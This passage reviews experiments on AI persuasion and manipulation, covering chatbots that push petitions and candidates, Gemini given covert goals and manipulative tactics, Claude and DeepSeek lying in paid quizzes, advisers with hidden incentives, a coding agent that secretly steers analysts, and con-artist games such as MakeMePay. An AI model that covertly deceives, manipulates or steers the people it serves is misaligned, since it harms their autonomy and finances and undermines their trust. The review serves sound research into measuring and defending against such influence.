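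The differences between more and less successful conditions provide stronger evidence. Participants rated how much they had learned from the conversation. In the first experiment, conditions with higher ratings also changed opinions more (r = 0.87), but they did not produce more signatures (r = −0.15). The 95% intervals around these correlations don't overlap. The correlations were almost the same in the second experiment (0.85 and −0.16), for which the researchers had preregistered the analysis.

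The information prompt also affected opinions and signing differently. In the first experiment, it raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other prompts, but its effect on signing was about the same as theirs. In the second, the strategy that changed opinions least moved them by only 0.02 standard deviations, although every strategy raised signing by at least 16 percentage points. Someone who measured only opinions could have concluded that this strategy had no effect.

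This may be because the two outcomes depend on different people. Opinions changed mainly among participants who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from those who did. Political scientists call the first effect persuasion and the second mobilisation. Supporters need few further facts but may need a reason to act now. The researchers checked whether the pattern arose only because supporters had no room left to move on the opinion scale, and concluded that it did not.

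These correlations mean that a ranking of models or prompts by opinion change may poorly predict their ranking by action. They compare methods, not individuals, so they don't rule out that changing a person's mind affects whether that person signs.

The same problem affects the scaling curves. In the 2025 conversation experiments, larger models changed opinions more, and so did models that made more claims. If stronger models change opinions mainly by supplying more facts, and facts do little to get people to sign petitions, their effect on behaviour could rise more slowly with scale than their effect on opinions, or not at all. It could also rise faster if stronger models become better at getting people to commit, which an opinion scale might miss. The petition experiments can't show which is true, because they used only large commercial models, whose effects were broadly similar.

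### Eight strategies and a free choice

The second experiment compared eight strategies, with about 1,000 people in each. For seven of them, the researchers told the model to use one approach throughout the conversation. For the eighth, which they call "mega", they described the other seven to the model and let it use any or none of them as the conversation went on.

| Strategy | What the model tried to do | Effect on signing |
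|---|---|---|
| Mega | Choose freely among the other seven | 23.7 pp |
| Implementation intentions | Get the person to plan when, where and how they would act | 21.2 pp |
| Commitment escalation | Lead the person from shared values to an explicit pledge | 20.6 pp |
| Emotional activation | Arouse empathy and moral outrage with vivid images | 16.2 to 20.6 pp |
| Identity labelling | Describe the person as someone who acts on their values | 16.2 to 20.6 pp |
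| Anticipated regret | Have the person imagine how they would feel if they did nothing | 16.2 to 20.6 pp |
| Information on impact | Show what an individual action achieves | 16.2 to 20.6 pp |
| Information on the issue | Give facts and evidence about the cause | 16.2 pp |

If the groups were equal in size, the overall effect of 19.7 pp means the four strategies in the middle averaged about 19 pp.

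The only prompt that let the model change tactics ranked first of the eight, which seems to be the best evidence so far that real-time adaptation works. In the 2025 experiments, by contrast, a similar prompt changed opinions less than an instruction to use facts did. However, the adaptive prompt's lead over the best single strategy here was only 2.5 pp. This could easily be due to chance, because with 1,000 people in each group, the 95% interval around the difference extends about 4 pp either way. Its lead over the average of the other seven prompts, about 4.6 pp, is less likely to be due to chance.

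Even if the mega prompt's lead is real, it may not come from adaptation, because the model may have used several tactics on everyone. After the conversation, participants rated how strongly they had experienced what each strategy was meant to produce, such as regret or a concrete plan. The mega prompt scored high on nearly all of them. Combining tactics would likely produce this result whether or not the model chose them to suit the person. Giving some participants the mix of tactics that the model had chosen for someone else would separate the effect of tailoring from the effect of combining tactics.

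The two best single strategies do rely on conversation in another way. A static message can include a request for a plan or a pledge, but only a conversation allows a follow-up request for a more specific answer. If this follow-up matters, the conversation advantage could be larger for actions than for opinions. However, these strategies beat the middle four by only about 2 pp, which is again within the range of chance.

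Evidence about the issue has usually worked best for changing opinions, but every other strategy did better at getting petition signatures. Some of those strategies, such as appeals to outrage or regret, are not always manipulative, but they can more easily be used to bypass a person's judgement than evidence can. Tests on opinions may therefore understate how much manipulative tactics can affect behaviour.

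Hackenburg and colleagues caution that signing a petition takes little effort, so the results may not hold for more demanding actions. The small differences between tactics also fit their earlier point that reach often matters more than persuasiveness.

### Conversations with voters

The largest experiments on elections measured what people said they would do. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, December 2025) reports experiments on the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. Participants rated the two leading candidates against each other on a 0 to 100 scale, named the issue that mattered most to them and explained their view of it. In the United States, half the participants named a personal quality of the candidates instead. Each person then exchanged several messages with an AI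 that argued for one of the two candidates, chosen at random.

The researchers compared people who had talked to the opposing AIs. The Canadian and Polish figures in this table are for the standard prompt, which told the AI to be polite and use facts.

| Election | Difference in candidate preference (95% interval) | Difference in stated vote, by candidate |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.9 points (2.0 to 3.7) | Harris 3.1 pp, Trump 2.2 pp |
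| Canada | 10.0 points (7.5 to 12.6) | Carney 8.4 pp, Poilievre 9.8 pp |
| Poland | 9.9 points (6.7 to 13.2) | Trzaskowski 9.5 pp, Nawrocki 6.3 pp |

The two AIs argued for opposing candidates, so these figures are not comparable with effects measured against a neutral control group. In Canada, people moved 4.6 points towards Carney after talking to the pro-Carney AI and 5.2 points towards Poilievre after talking to the pro-Poilievre AI. One conversation had an effect of about 5 points in Canada and Poland, and about 1.4 points in the United States if the two AIs were equally effective. The researchers think the American effect was smaller because voters already knew so much about Trump.

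The often-repeated comparison with advertising uses a more favourable number than the average. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) reports that the pro-Harris AI moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points, roughly four times the effect of advertisements tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections, which puts an advertisement's effect at about 1 point. The 3.9 points come from opponents of Harris who discussed policy, the combination in which the AI was most persuasive. For the pro-Trump AI, AIhub reports 1.51 points and Science in Poland reports 2.3. The average across all participants was 1.4 points, much closer to the effect of an advertisement, and in their reply to the journal's referees, published with *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, the researchers called the effects "not that much larger".

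The conditions differ as well. A conversation took about eight minutes, far longer than a typical advertisement. The researchers also told American participants that the AI was neutral, which a party's own chatbot could not honestly claim. Aggarwal and colleagues (2023) warn that survey experiments may overstate the effect of advertising because they make people attend to the ads. Paid conversations may overstate a chatbot's effect for the same reason. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, add that real voters hear many competing messages and can ignore a chatbot.

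Nobody knows whether these conversations would have changed any votes. To avoid influencing the result, the researchers told participants before election day what the AI had been doing, so they measured only stated intentions. The American data resemble the petition results in one respect: preferences changed mostly among a candidate's opponents, while the stated likelihood of voting rose mostly among supporters. But the models were instructed to encourage only their own candidate's supporters to vote, which explains part of that pattern.

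### What happened when the AI stopped tailoring

The Polish experiment also contains one of the most direct tests of adaptation. Some participants talked to an AI that had no information about them and was told not to adjust to their concerns, arguments or reactions. It briefly acknowledged each message, then returned to arguments meant for a general audience. Because these participants still had a conversation, they come close to the control group needed to isolate the effect of adaptation.

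The difference between the opposing AIs fell from 9.9 to 8.4 points, but the drop was not statistically significant. The interval for the change runs from a loss of 6.0 points to a gain of 2.9, so adaptation could account for more than half of the effect or for none of it. Banning facts reduced the difference much more, by 5.9 points in Canada and 7.7 in Poland, though one referee objected that the prompt also banned reasoning.

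Tailoring might matter more for getting supporters to vote, but the evidence for this may well be a chance result. Among Trzaskowski's supporters, the standard AI raised the stated likelihood of voting by 4.4 points, while the AI that did not tailor its messages had no such effect. However, an AI that had the personal information but no advice on how to persuade also had no such effect, and Nawrocki's supporters showed no similar pattern.

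Lin and colleagues also randomised the model, using GPT, DeepSeek and Llama models in Canada and GPT and DeepSeek models in Poland. They found no significant differences in persuasiveness and told the referees that their results were robust to the choice of model. The estimates are too imprecise to show that the models were equally persuasive. In Canada, the difference between opposing AIs was 2.4 points smaller with Llama than with GPT, with an interval from 8.5 points smaller to 3.7 points larger. In Poland, it was 3.7 points larger with DeepSeek than with GPT, with an interval from 2.5 points smaller to 10.0 points larger. An improvement as large as the one Hackenburg and colleagues found for a tenfold increase in compute would be too small to detect in these data.

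## Experiments in which the AI is told to manipulate or deceive

The chatbots in the petition and election experiments had a hidden aim, but most of their instructions called for facts, politeness or ordinary campaigning techniques. In a few other experiments, the AI was told to use unfair tactics or to lead people to a worse choice. These experiments can show whether manipulation makes a model more persuasive than argument alone.

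Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran the largest of these experiments. They tested one model, Gemini 3 Pro, in nine studies with 10,101 people: 3,590 in the United Kingdom, 3,749 in the United States and 2,762 in India. The researchers randomly assigned about a third of the participants to each of three conditions. The control group read six short information cards that favoured one side. The second group chatted for at least five turns with Gemini, which had a covert goal and instructions to argue for one side without inventing facts or deceiving (the "goal-only prompt"). For the third group, the researchers gave Gemini a covert goal and also told it to use specific manipulative tactics (the "manipulation prompt").

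The studies covered three domains. In public policy, participants considered a national proposal, such as letting the police use live facial recognition. Afterwards they could sign a petition and donate part of a $3 or £3 bonus to a campaign group.

In the finance experiment, participants believed they were testing an AI investment platform. They divided an imaginary $1,000 between a steady fund of 500 large companies and a risky fund of robotics, AI and space companies. They could then ask to see a financial adviser, or stake a bonus of about $1 on their chosen split. The researchers told them that the stake would double, stay the same or halve, depending on a replay of past market data.

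In the health domain, participants compared two supplements. For example, one sleeping tablet worked within 20 minutes for 90% of users but left 30% of them groggy the next morning, while the alternative was slower and had few side effects. Participants could ask to consult a health adviser or trade part of their bonus for a short trial. The funds, supplements, campaign groups and market replay were all fictitious, so nobody could come to harm.

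### What the odds ratios hide

The researchers counted two kinds of belief change, depending on where a person started. If someone rates a policy at 60 out of 100 and the AI supports it, their belief counts as strengthened once they move at least halfway to 100, which means reaching 80. If the AI opposes the policy, their belief counts as flipped once they drop below 50. A move from 51 to 49 therefore counts as much as a move from 95 to 5.

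The table gives the share of people in each condition whose belief changed, followed by the odds ratio relative to the cards and its 95% interval. The percentages come from the participant counts in the paper's appendix.

| Belief change | Cards | Goal-only prompt | Manipulation prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, strengthened | 47% | 55%; 1.39 (1.12 to 1.73) | 56%; 1.46 (1.17 to 1.81) |
| Policy, flipped | 31% | 46%; 1.83 (1.43 to 2.35) | 49%; 2.10 (1.64 to 2.69) |
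| Finance, strengthened | 17% | 42%; 3.53 (2.71 to 4.61) | 49%; 4.76 (3.65 to 6.21) |
| Finance, flipped | 35% | 62%; 3.05 (2.33 to 3.98) | 65%; 3.44 (2.63 to 4.51) |
| Health, strengthened | 58% | 50%; 0.73 (0.58 to 0.93) | 59%; 1.04 (0.82 to 1.32) |
| Health, flipped | 46% | 41%; 0.79 (0.62 to 1.02) | 55%; 1.42 (1.11 to 1.82) |

Akbulut and colleagues summarise their results with odds ratios comparing the AI with the cards, and by this measure the AI was most effective in finance and least effective in health. However, the AI with the manipulation prompt strengthened beliefs more often in health (59% of cases) than in finance (49%). The odds ratio is higher in finance because the finance cards strengthened only 17% of beliefs, while the health cards strengthened 58%. The health cards may have done better because they took the form of reviews by other users, while the finance cards summarised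 analysts' opinions. The researchers acknowledge that differences between the cards could explain part of the pattern.

In health, the goal-only prompt did significantly worse than the cards at strengthening beliefs. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated how knowledgeable the AI was at 2.8 in those conversations, compared with 4.1 in finance and 4.3 in policy, and they found it more repetitive. The researchers suspect that safety training on health topics made Gemini stick closely to the information in its prompt. If so, the result is weak evidence that people resist manipulation when their health is at stake, because it mostly reflects Gemini's caution.

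Effects on behaviour were smaller. The table uses the same format.

| Action | Cards | Goal-only prompt | Manipulation prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign a petition | 34% | 39%; 1.25 (1.06 to 1.48) | 40%; 1.34 (1.13 to 1.58) |
| Donate to a campaign group | 12% | 15%; 1.25 (0.98 to 1.58) | 15%; 1.25 (0.99 to 1.58) |
| Ask for a financial adviser | 17% | 19%; 1.16 (0.93 to 1.45) | 20%; 1.20 (0.96 to 1.49) |
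| Stake the bonus | 52% | 60%; 1.38 (1.16 to 1.63) | 62%; 1.52 (1.28 to 1.81) |
| Ask for a health adviser | 20% | 21%; 1.05 (0.85 to 1.29) | 21%; 1.07 (0.87 to 1.32) |
| Pay for a supplement trial | 10% | 10%; 1.02 (0.77 to 1.36) | 11%; 1.16 (0.87 to 1.53) |

Only signing petitions and staking the bonus rose significantly, and both are imperfect measures of action. Participants saw a petition that matched their final position, and by the paper's definition a signature counted only if the petition also matched the AI's goal. Some of the extra signatures therefore result directly from the change in beliefs. In finance, people could stake the bonus on their own split even if they had ignored the AI's advice, so the rise may partly reflect greater confidence after a long talk about investing.

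These results don't measure the conversation advantage in the strict sense either, because the cards used prewritten arguments rather than text by Gemini, and contained far less material than the chats.

Indian participants also differed significantly from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. In policy and health, they were more willing to act even though fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. But these tests combined all three conditions, including the one with cards, so they show that Indian participants responded differently to the tasks in general, but not whether the AI influenced them more or less than the cards did.

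### More manipulative replies, similar results

To measure propensity, Akbulut and colleagues used a language model judge to check every reply in the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, false promises, false urgency, pressure to conform, attacks on an out-group, attempts to make people doubt their own perception, and attempts to make them doubt the sources around them. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of replies with the manipulation prompt and in 8.8% with the goal-only prompt.

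The manipulation prompt made manipulative replies more than three times as common as the goal-only prompt did, but it changed policy beliefs only slightly more often. It strengthened 56% of them, compared with 55% for the goal-only prompt, and flipped 49%, compared with 46%. Across all domains, the two prompts differed significantly on only three of the 12 outcomes, and the manipulation prompt had the larger effect on each: strengthened beliefs in finance and both kinds of belief change in health.

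This is good evidence that counting manipulative cues is a poor way to predict how many people a model will sway, but weaker evidence that manipulation doesn't work. The 95% interval around the 3-point gap in flipped policy beliefs extends about 6 points either way, so the manipulation prompt could have raised the share of people who flipped by about 9 percentage points. Most replies under that prompt also contained no cues, which limits how much effect the cues could have had.

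The three exceptions are hard to interpret because the researchers counted cues only in policy, the one domain for which they had validated the judge. We therefore don't know how often Gemini used the tactics in health, where the manipulation prompt had its clearest effect. The prompt may have worked there by making an overcautious chatbot answer more freely, rather than by making it more manipulative. In health, it raised participants' ratings of how knowledgeable the AI was from 2.8 to 3.3, and of how helpful it was from 2.7 to 3.2, while ratings in the other two domains hardly changed.

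The cue counts are uncertain. The judge agreed with experts on 95% of clear examples, but it matched human raters on only 57% of a set of difficult cases. When experts labelled some of these difficult cases, their agreement with the judge was 0.15, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their agreement with lay raters was slightly below 0. Readers can disagree about whether a borderline reply, such as a warning about crime, is a fair point or fearmongering. The gap between 30.3% and 8.8% is large enough that considerable error would not eliminate it, but the 8.8% may include many false alarms.

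Gemini also used manipulative cues more often when Akbulut and colleagues replaced the human participants with a language model playing their part. The share of replies containing a cue rose to 64.5% when Gemini was told to manipulate and 22.3% when it was only given something to argue for. In the same simulations, a version of Gemini that only helped the simulated person decide used a cue in 1.9% of its replies, so giving the model something to argue for made manipulative replies about 12 times as common, even without an instruction to manipulate.

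### Which tactics went with a change of mind

Akbulut and colleagues also checked whether people were more likely to change their minds in conversations that contained a particular cue. Attacks on an out-group and attempts to cast doubt on other sources were associated with more belief change, while appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less. No cue was significantly associated with behaviour.

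An AI that adapts chooses its tactics in response to the person, so these correlations are misleading and don't establish that fear and guilt backfire. If Gemini turned to guilt mainly when someone would not change their mind, guilt would appear in the least successful conversations even if it worked better than anything else the model could have tried at that point. The positive correlations have the same weakness. A person who already distrusts the media may invite the model to criticise the media, and may also be easier to persuade.

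Randomising the cue would solve this. At a given turn, the software could randomly allow or block an appeal to guilt in the next reply, and the researchers could compare people who had reached the same point in similar conversations. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, Google's summary of the research (King, 2026), says that some tactics "may be more likely to result in harmful outcomes" and that this needs further study, which is as much as the correlations support.

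### Comparing one Gemini model with the next

The experiment covers a single model, so it can't show how manipulation scales with capability. It builds on the tests that Google reported when it released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, adding the cue counts and more detail on domains and countries. King says that Google uses these evaluations as the foundation for testing its models against an exploratory risk threshold for manipulation. In principle, results from each new Gemini model could therefore be compared to measure how manipulation scales.

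Results from different models would be comparable only if Google kept the cards the same. With the manipulation prompt, Gemini strengthened 49% of beliefs in finance, an odds ratio of 4.76 relative to the cards. If the finance cards had worked as well as the policy cards, which strengthened 47%, the same 49% would have given an odds ratio of about 1.1. A developer who improved the cards between two models could therefore make the newer model look harmless even if it was more persuasive.

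Google would also need large samples to detect a gain of a few points per generation, which is about what the scaling curves for persuasion suggest. Suppose it tested a later model with the same number of people and the cards again flipped 35% of beliefs in finance. The new model would have to flip about 73%, compared with Gemini 3 Pro's 65%, before the difference between the two odds ratios was statistically significant.

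Even a clear difference between models could mislead, because developers also change how readily a model follows harmful instructions. A more capable model that refused the manipulation prompt, or only partly complied, would score lower than its predecessor. That score would be accurate for the released product but would understate what someone could achieve after removing its safeguards. Reporting refusals, cue rates and efficacy side by side would help show whether a model scored lower because it was less able to manipulate or because it complied less.

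King says that Google will extend the research to audio, video, images and AI agents. Those tests would be more realistic, but without a parallel text version their results could not be added to the existing series. Google has also released its study materials, so outside researchers could test several models from different developers in the same way at the same time. That would avoid most of these problems, because every model would be tested with the same cards and the same pool of participants.

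### Lying to people who are paid to be right

Questions about policies and investments rarely have a correct answer, so it is hard to say whether a persuaded person has been misled. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025; often cited as Schoenegger et al.) used quiz questions instead. Each of 888 quiz-takers answered ten two-option questions on trivia, illusions and short-term forecasts, and earned money for correct answers. A fifth worked alone. The others chatted in real time about each question with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or one of 354 human persuaders, who earned money when the quiz-taker chose the answer they argued for.

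For each question, the persuader had to argue for either the right answer or the wrong one, chosen at random. The quiz-takers knew that the persuader could be a person or an AI and might give unhelpful input. In a follow-up study, other people took a similar quiz, either alone or with DeepSeek v3.

| Persuader | Correct answers when working alone | When the persuader argued for the right answer | When the persuader argued for the wrong answer |
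|---|---|---|---|
| Paid humans | 70.2% | 78.0% (+7.8 pp) | 62.4% (−7.8 pp) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 82.4% (+12.2 pp) | 55.1% (−15.1 pp) |
| DeepSeek v3 | 75.3% | 83.6% (+8.3 pp) | 57.8% (−17.5 pp) |

When arguing for the wrong answer, Claude lowered people's accuracy about twice as much as the paid humans did. Both models changed people's accuracy more when lying than when telling the truth. This doesn't mean that lies are more persuasive, because people working alone already got at least 70% of the questions right and so had much more room to get worse than to improve.

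Claude and DeepSeek can't be ranked from these results. DeepSeek lowered accuracy by 2.4 points more than Claude did, but the 95% interval for that difference is about 7.5 points either way. Claude had the larger advantage over human persuaders, with people going along with its wrong answers 10.3 points more often than with the humans', compared with 6.5 points for DeepSeek against the same humans. The models were tested in separate studies with partly different questions, since the follow-up replaced the forecasts with questions on finance and conspiracy theories. The comparison between DeepSeek and the humans uses only the question types that both studies shared.

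Claude's lead over the humans also shrank as the quiz went on. It began at about 13 points and fell by one point per question, which would leave about 4 points by the tenth. The decline came mainly from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. Liu and colleagues looked at quiz-takers who had remained at least 80% sure of the correct answer while Claude argued against it. Compliance with Claude was 72.6% before such an experience and 60.5% after it. Compliance with human persuaders barely changed, which makes it less likely that the drop occurred only because the people who had this experience were more sceptical.

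A conversation also lets the target adapt. People have more chances to notice deception over ten exchanges than when reading a single static message. The setting probably exaggerates this protection, because Claude had to lie on about half the questions and the quiz-takers knew that their partner might mislead them. A fraudster's AI could give accurate information for a week and lie only once, when the money is due.

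Message length seems to have mattered less here than in the contest with debaters. Claude wrote about 70 words per question and the humans about 14. Longer text went with slightly more compliance, but the link was no longer significant once Liu and colleagues adjusted for the style of the messages. Claude's use of words that express complete certainty, such as "totally", accounted for its lead better than any other feature. But DeepSeek used such words even more often and was less persuasive overall. Nobody varied the wording at random, so Claude may have sounded certain in the same messages in which it gave its best arguments.

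### Advisers with hidden incentives

Unlike the quiz-takers, who knew that their partner might be working against them, people who ask a chatbot for advice usually assume that it is trying to help them. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when it isn't. Each of the 233 participants considered three imaginary situations, either financial, such as choosing a fitness tracker, or emotional, such as handling a fight with a close friend. Each situation had one good option and three bad ones, such as buying a product with a costly subscription or blaming oneself.

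Participants rated the options, discussed them with an AI adviser, and rated them again. One adviser served the participant's interests. Another had the hidden aim of promoting a particular bad option, and a third had the same aim plus a list of manipulation strategies from the psychological literature. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), which covers the version published in *PNAS* in September 2026, reports that each conversation lasted at least ten turns and that the advisers had the participants' personality profiles. The prompt for the hidden aim awarded 100 points if the participant chose the targeted option, 50 for another bad option and 0 for the best.

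| Share of cases | Honest adviser | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to a bad option, financial | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Switched to a bad option, emotional | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Switched to the best option, financial | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Switched to the best option, emotional | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The preprint gives inconsistent financial figures. Its abstract gives 35.8% for the honest adviser and 62.3% for the adviser with only a hidden aim, which would narrow the gap between them from 33 to 27 points. Nonalgorithmic reports that in the journal version, the hidden aims multiplied the odds of preferring a bad option by roughly five to eight.

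These gaps compare people who had a misleading adviser with people who had an honest one. They don't show how far the misleading adviser moved people from the choices they would have made without advice, because the honest adviser also moved people, towards the best option. The quiz experiment included a group that worked alone, so the two advisers' effects can be measured separately.

Supplying the manipulation strategies made no visible difference, which resembles what Akbulut and colleagues found in most of their comparisons. But the study is small. If the groups were equal in size, the 95% interval around the gap between the two advisers with a hidden aim extends about 13 points either way in the financial scenarios, so the strategies could still have produced a useful gain. An adviser given only the hidden aim may also have manipulated people without a list of strategies, because it's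 hard to recommend a product that doesn't exist without deceiving anyone.

The strategies did make participants more suspicious of the adviser. In the financial scenarios, 28.9% of participants mentioned signs of an ulterior motive unprompted when the adviser had the strategies, compared with 13.2% when it had only the hidden aim and none when it was honest. Even so, 78.9% and 86.8% of participants found the two advisers with a hidden aim helpful. A company that relied on user satisfaction to detect manipulation would have missed most of it.

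Sabour and colleagues also recorded which strategies the AI chose. It tried to make the person feel good in 45.8% of its replies in emotional scenarios, compared with 29.8% in financial ones, and used guilt about twice as often in emotional scenarios. In financial scenarios, it used diversion, justification, false urgency and invented information more often. The AI therefore adapted its strategies to the subject. The figures don't show whether it also adapted to the person, or whether either kind of adaptation helped, since a fixed list of tactics for each subject might have worked as well. The experiment compares different instructions rather than models of different capability.

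### Experts and an agent with a secret preference

An AI can have a covert goal without manipulating anyone to achieve it. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (October 2026), Anthropic researchers Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin ran an experiment of this kind with experts, who might seem harder to influence. They asked 50 professional analysts to evaluate an advisory programme for farmers with the help of an AI coding agent, and to recommend whether to expand or end it. The data and the farming cooperative were made up. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) adds that the agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and the task took about an hour.

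The analysts faced four methodological choices, each with two defensible answers. One, described by Turner (2026) in *AI advice and expert judgment*, was whether to measure the harvest per hectare or per dollar spent. Unknown to the analysts, a coin flip decided which answer the agent would favour. The agent had to make the best honest case for that answer and, according to KIberblick, change its view if the data clearly contradicted it.

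The analysts chose the agent's side 86% of the time. An agent with no influence would have scored 50%, because the coin would have matched the analysts' own preference half the time. Put differently, an analyst was 72 points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative. The agent's preference also made analysts 53 points more likely to abandon a side they had already taken.

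When asked afterwards to justify their choices, 77% of the analysts repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's.

The 72 points aren't comparable to the 15 points by which Claude lowered quiz scores. The analysts were choosing between reasonable alternatives, so they lost nothing by agreeing with the agent and saved themselves work, whereas the quiz-takers lost money by giving in. Herdağdelen and colleagues say the analysts may have been persuaded or may just have gone along. The sample is also small, and KIberblick reports that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had begun.

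A coin flip also decided which final recommendation the agent would favour, and this moved the analysts by only 17 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). But the agent's preferences on the four earlier choices were enough to predict 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. This analysis was exploratory. If it holds up, an agent that works with someone on a long task can steer the conclusion through a series of small technical choices, without having to persuade them of the conclusion directly.

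Tests that ask for one opinion before and after a chat would not detect this kind of influence. This influence may also grow with capability in a way the persuasion experiments don't measure, because people give longer and more consequential tasks to agents that do them well. All 50 analysts worked with the same agent, so the experiment can't show whether a weaker agent would have had less influence.

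## Red-team tests with human, simulated and model targets

In a red-team exercise, researchers give a model a harmful aim, such as getting money out of someone, and measure how often it succeeds. Success is something a real attacker would want, unlike a shift on an opinion scale. It also depends on conversation, because the model has to respond when a target hesitates or asks questions.

*Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) describes an early test of this kind. Paid participants chatted with Gemini 1.0 models of different sizes, which tried to win their trust, get them to click on links, persuade them to give up money or plant false beliefs. Testing different sizes of the same model family on real people is a good way to measure how manipulation scales. Across all their tests, which also covered cyber-attacks and other risks,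 the researchers found no strongly dangerous capabilities but some early warning signs in these models, which are now several generations old.

In a later trial, reported in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, researchers randomly assigned 502 people to chatbots that were either benign or instructed to draw out private details. The malicious chatbots obtained significantly more personal information. According to King's College London's *AI chatbots can be exploited to extract more personal information*, the best strategy was to reciprocate with sympathy, relatable stories about other people and promises of confidentiality, and users hardly noticed the risk.

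In Hackenburg and colleagues' political experiments, by contrast, the strategies that relied most on listening did worst. Listening may help more with extracting a secret, which requires the other person to talk, than with changing an opinion, which requires arguments. If so, experiments on policy opinions could underestimate how much responsiveness helps a fraudster.

Trials like this are slow and expensive, and researchers can't ethically pursue the most harmful aims with real people, so developers have often used a second model as the target.

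### Two games against GPT-4o

OpenAI used two such games. In MakeMePay, the tested model plays a con artist trying to get a payment from GPT-4o, which plays someone who has just received $100 and has instructions to use it rationally. OpenAI ran 1,000 conversations per model and recorded how often the model received any money and what share of the available $100,000 it extracted.

In MakeMeSay, the tested model receives a secret codeword, such as "crate", and has to get GPT-4o to say it without saying it first. GPT-4o is then told about the game and guesses the codeword. The tested model wins only if the guess is wrong, so it has to steer the conversation without being obvious.

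The scores come from system cards, the safety reports that OpenAI publishes with its models. The September 2024 version of the *o1 System Card* covers o1-mini and o1-preview, two early models trained to reason at length before answering. The December 2024 version covers the finished o1. The *GPT-4.5 System Card* (February 2025) gives scores for GPT-4.5 and for deep research, OpenAI's research agent, without its web browsing. "Before" and "after" mean before and after safety mitigations, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests.

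| Card | Model | Received a payment | Money extracted | Won MakeMeSay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | GPT-4o | 1.1% | 0.1% | 26.2% |
| | o1-mini, before | 14.8% | 2.1% | 48.1% |
| | o1-mini, after | 0.7% | 0.1% | 38.9% |
| | o1-preview, before | 25.8% | 4.6% | 49.8% |
| | o1-preview, after | 11.6% | 3.2% | 49.0% |
| December 2024 | o1, before | 24% | 5% | – |
| | o1, after | 27% | 4% | – |
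| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 57% | under 21% | 72% |
| | Deep research | under 57% | 21% | 24% |

In December, OpenAI put the o1 models about 20 percentage points ahead of GPT-4o in MakeMeSay.

Much of the variation in MakeMePay payment rates comes from refusals. Safety mitigations cut o1-mini's rate from 14.8% to 0.7%, and OpenAI attributes such drops mainly to models declining to play a con artist. GPT-4.5's rate is about 50 times GPT-4o's, but GPT-4o's 1.1% may also reflect refusals.

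The two MakeMePay measures also rank the models differently. GPT-4.5 received payments most often because it asked for small amounts, sometimes only $2 or $3 of the $100. Deep research received payments less often but collected the most money. Its 21% share was $21,000 from fewer than 570 payments, an average of at least $37 each. Asking for $2 resembles begging more than fraud, so an attacker would probably prefer deep research's results.

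MakeMeSay is a cleaner test because models don't refuse its innocuous instructions. OpenAI concluded in September 2024 that "model intelligence appears to correlate with success" in this game. Later results fit that conclusion less well. GPT-4.5 won far more often than deep research, although OpenAI says GPT-4.5 did worse than deep research on most of its other dangerous-capability tests. GPT-4.5 is the larger model and OpenAI had tuned it for natural conversation, so either scale or that tuning could explain its lead.

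The cards also report tests of static text. For the September card, people read pairs of short political messages and chose the more persuasive one. They preferred o1-preview's messages to GPT-4o's 48.8% of the time before mitigations and 53.9% after, which is close to a tie. The December result was similar, with people preferring o1's messages 47.1% of the time. In MakeMeSay, by contrast, o1-preview won nearly twice as often as GPT-4o.

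This result is consistent with newer models improving in conversation but not in single messages, but the target changed along with the format. People judged the messages, while GPT-4o was the target in the game. The human judges also compared texts with each other, and nobody measured whether the texts changed the judges' minds. The gap could therefore mean that o1-preview was better in conversation, or only that it was better at beating GPT-4o.

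### What came after the games

GPT-4.5's system card was among the last to report these scores. In it, OpenAI said it was reconsidering how to test persuasion, because real influence operations often rely on repeated exposure or emotional dependence. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks tracked under its Preparedness Framework, the policy behind the tests, and left it to be handled through usage rules and investigations of misuse.

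Outside groups kept using the games for a while. TakeOverBench, a site that tracks dangerous capabilities, chose MakeMeSay for its *Persuasion & manipulation* page mainly because OpenAI had adopted it. The page's headline score, 60% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, had not been updated for 13 months. The site calls for researchers to test new models regularly on people instead.

Some organisations, including Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), now use human participants in their manipulation tests. *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (AISI, 2026) reports that AISI has run dozens of studies with over 80,000 people. These studies are better evidence about people than the earlier games, which used GPT-4o as the target, but their results aren't on the same scale. Placing a 2026 model on the same scale as GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 would require running the games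 again, ideally with the same version of GPT-4o as the target.

### One round against three

A more systematic comparison of static and interactive persuasion between models comes from *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*. It is based on Bayesian persuasion, a branch of game theory about a sender who chooses what information to reveal and a receiver who updates their beliefs on it. The sender's gain is

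gain = v(belief after the message) − v(belief before)

where v is how much the sender benefits from what the receiver does at that belief. In the experiment, the receiver rated a claim from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support), and the gain was the number of points by which its rating moved in the sender's favour.

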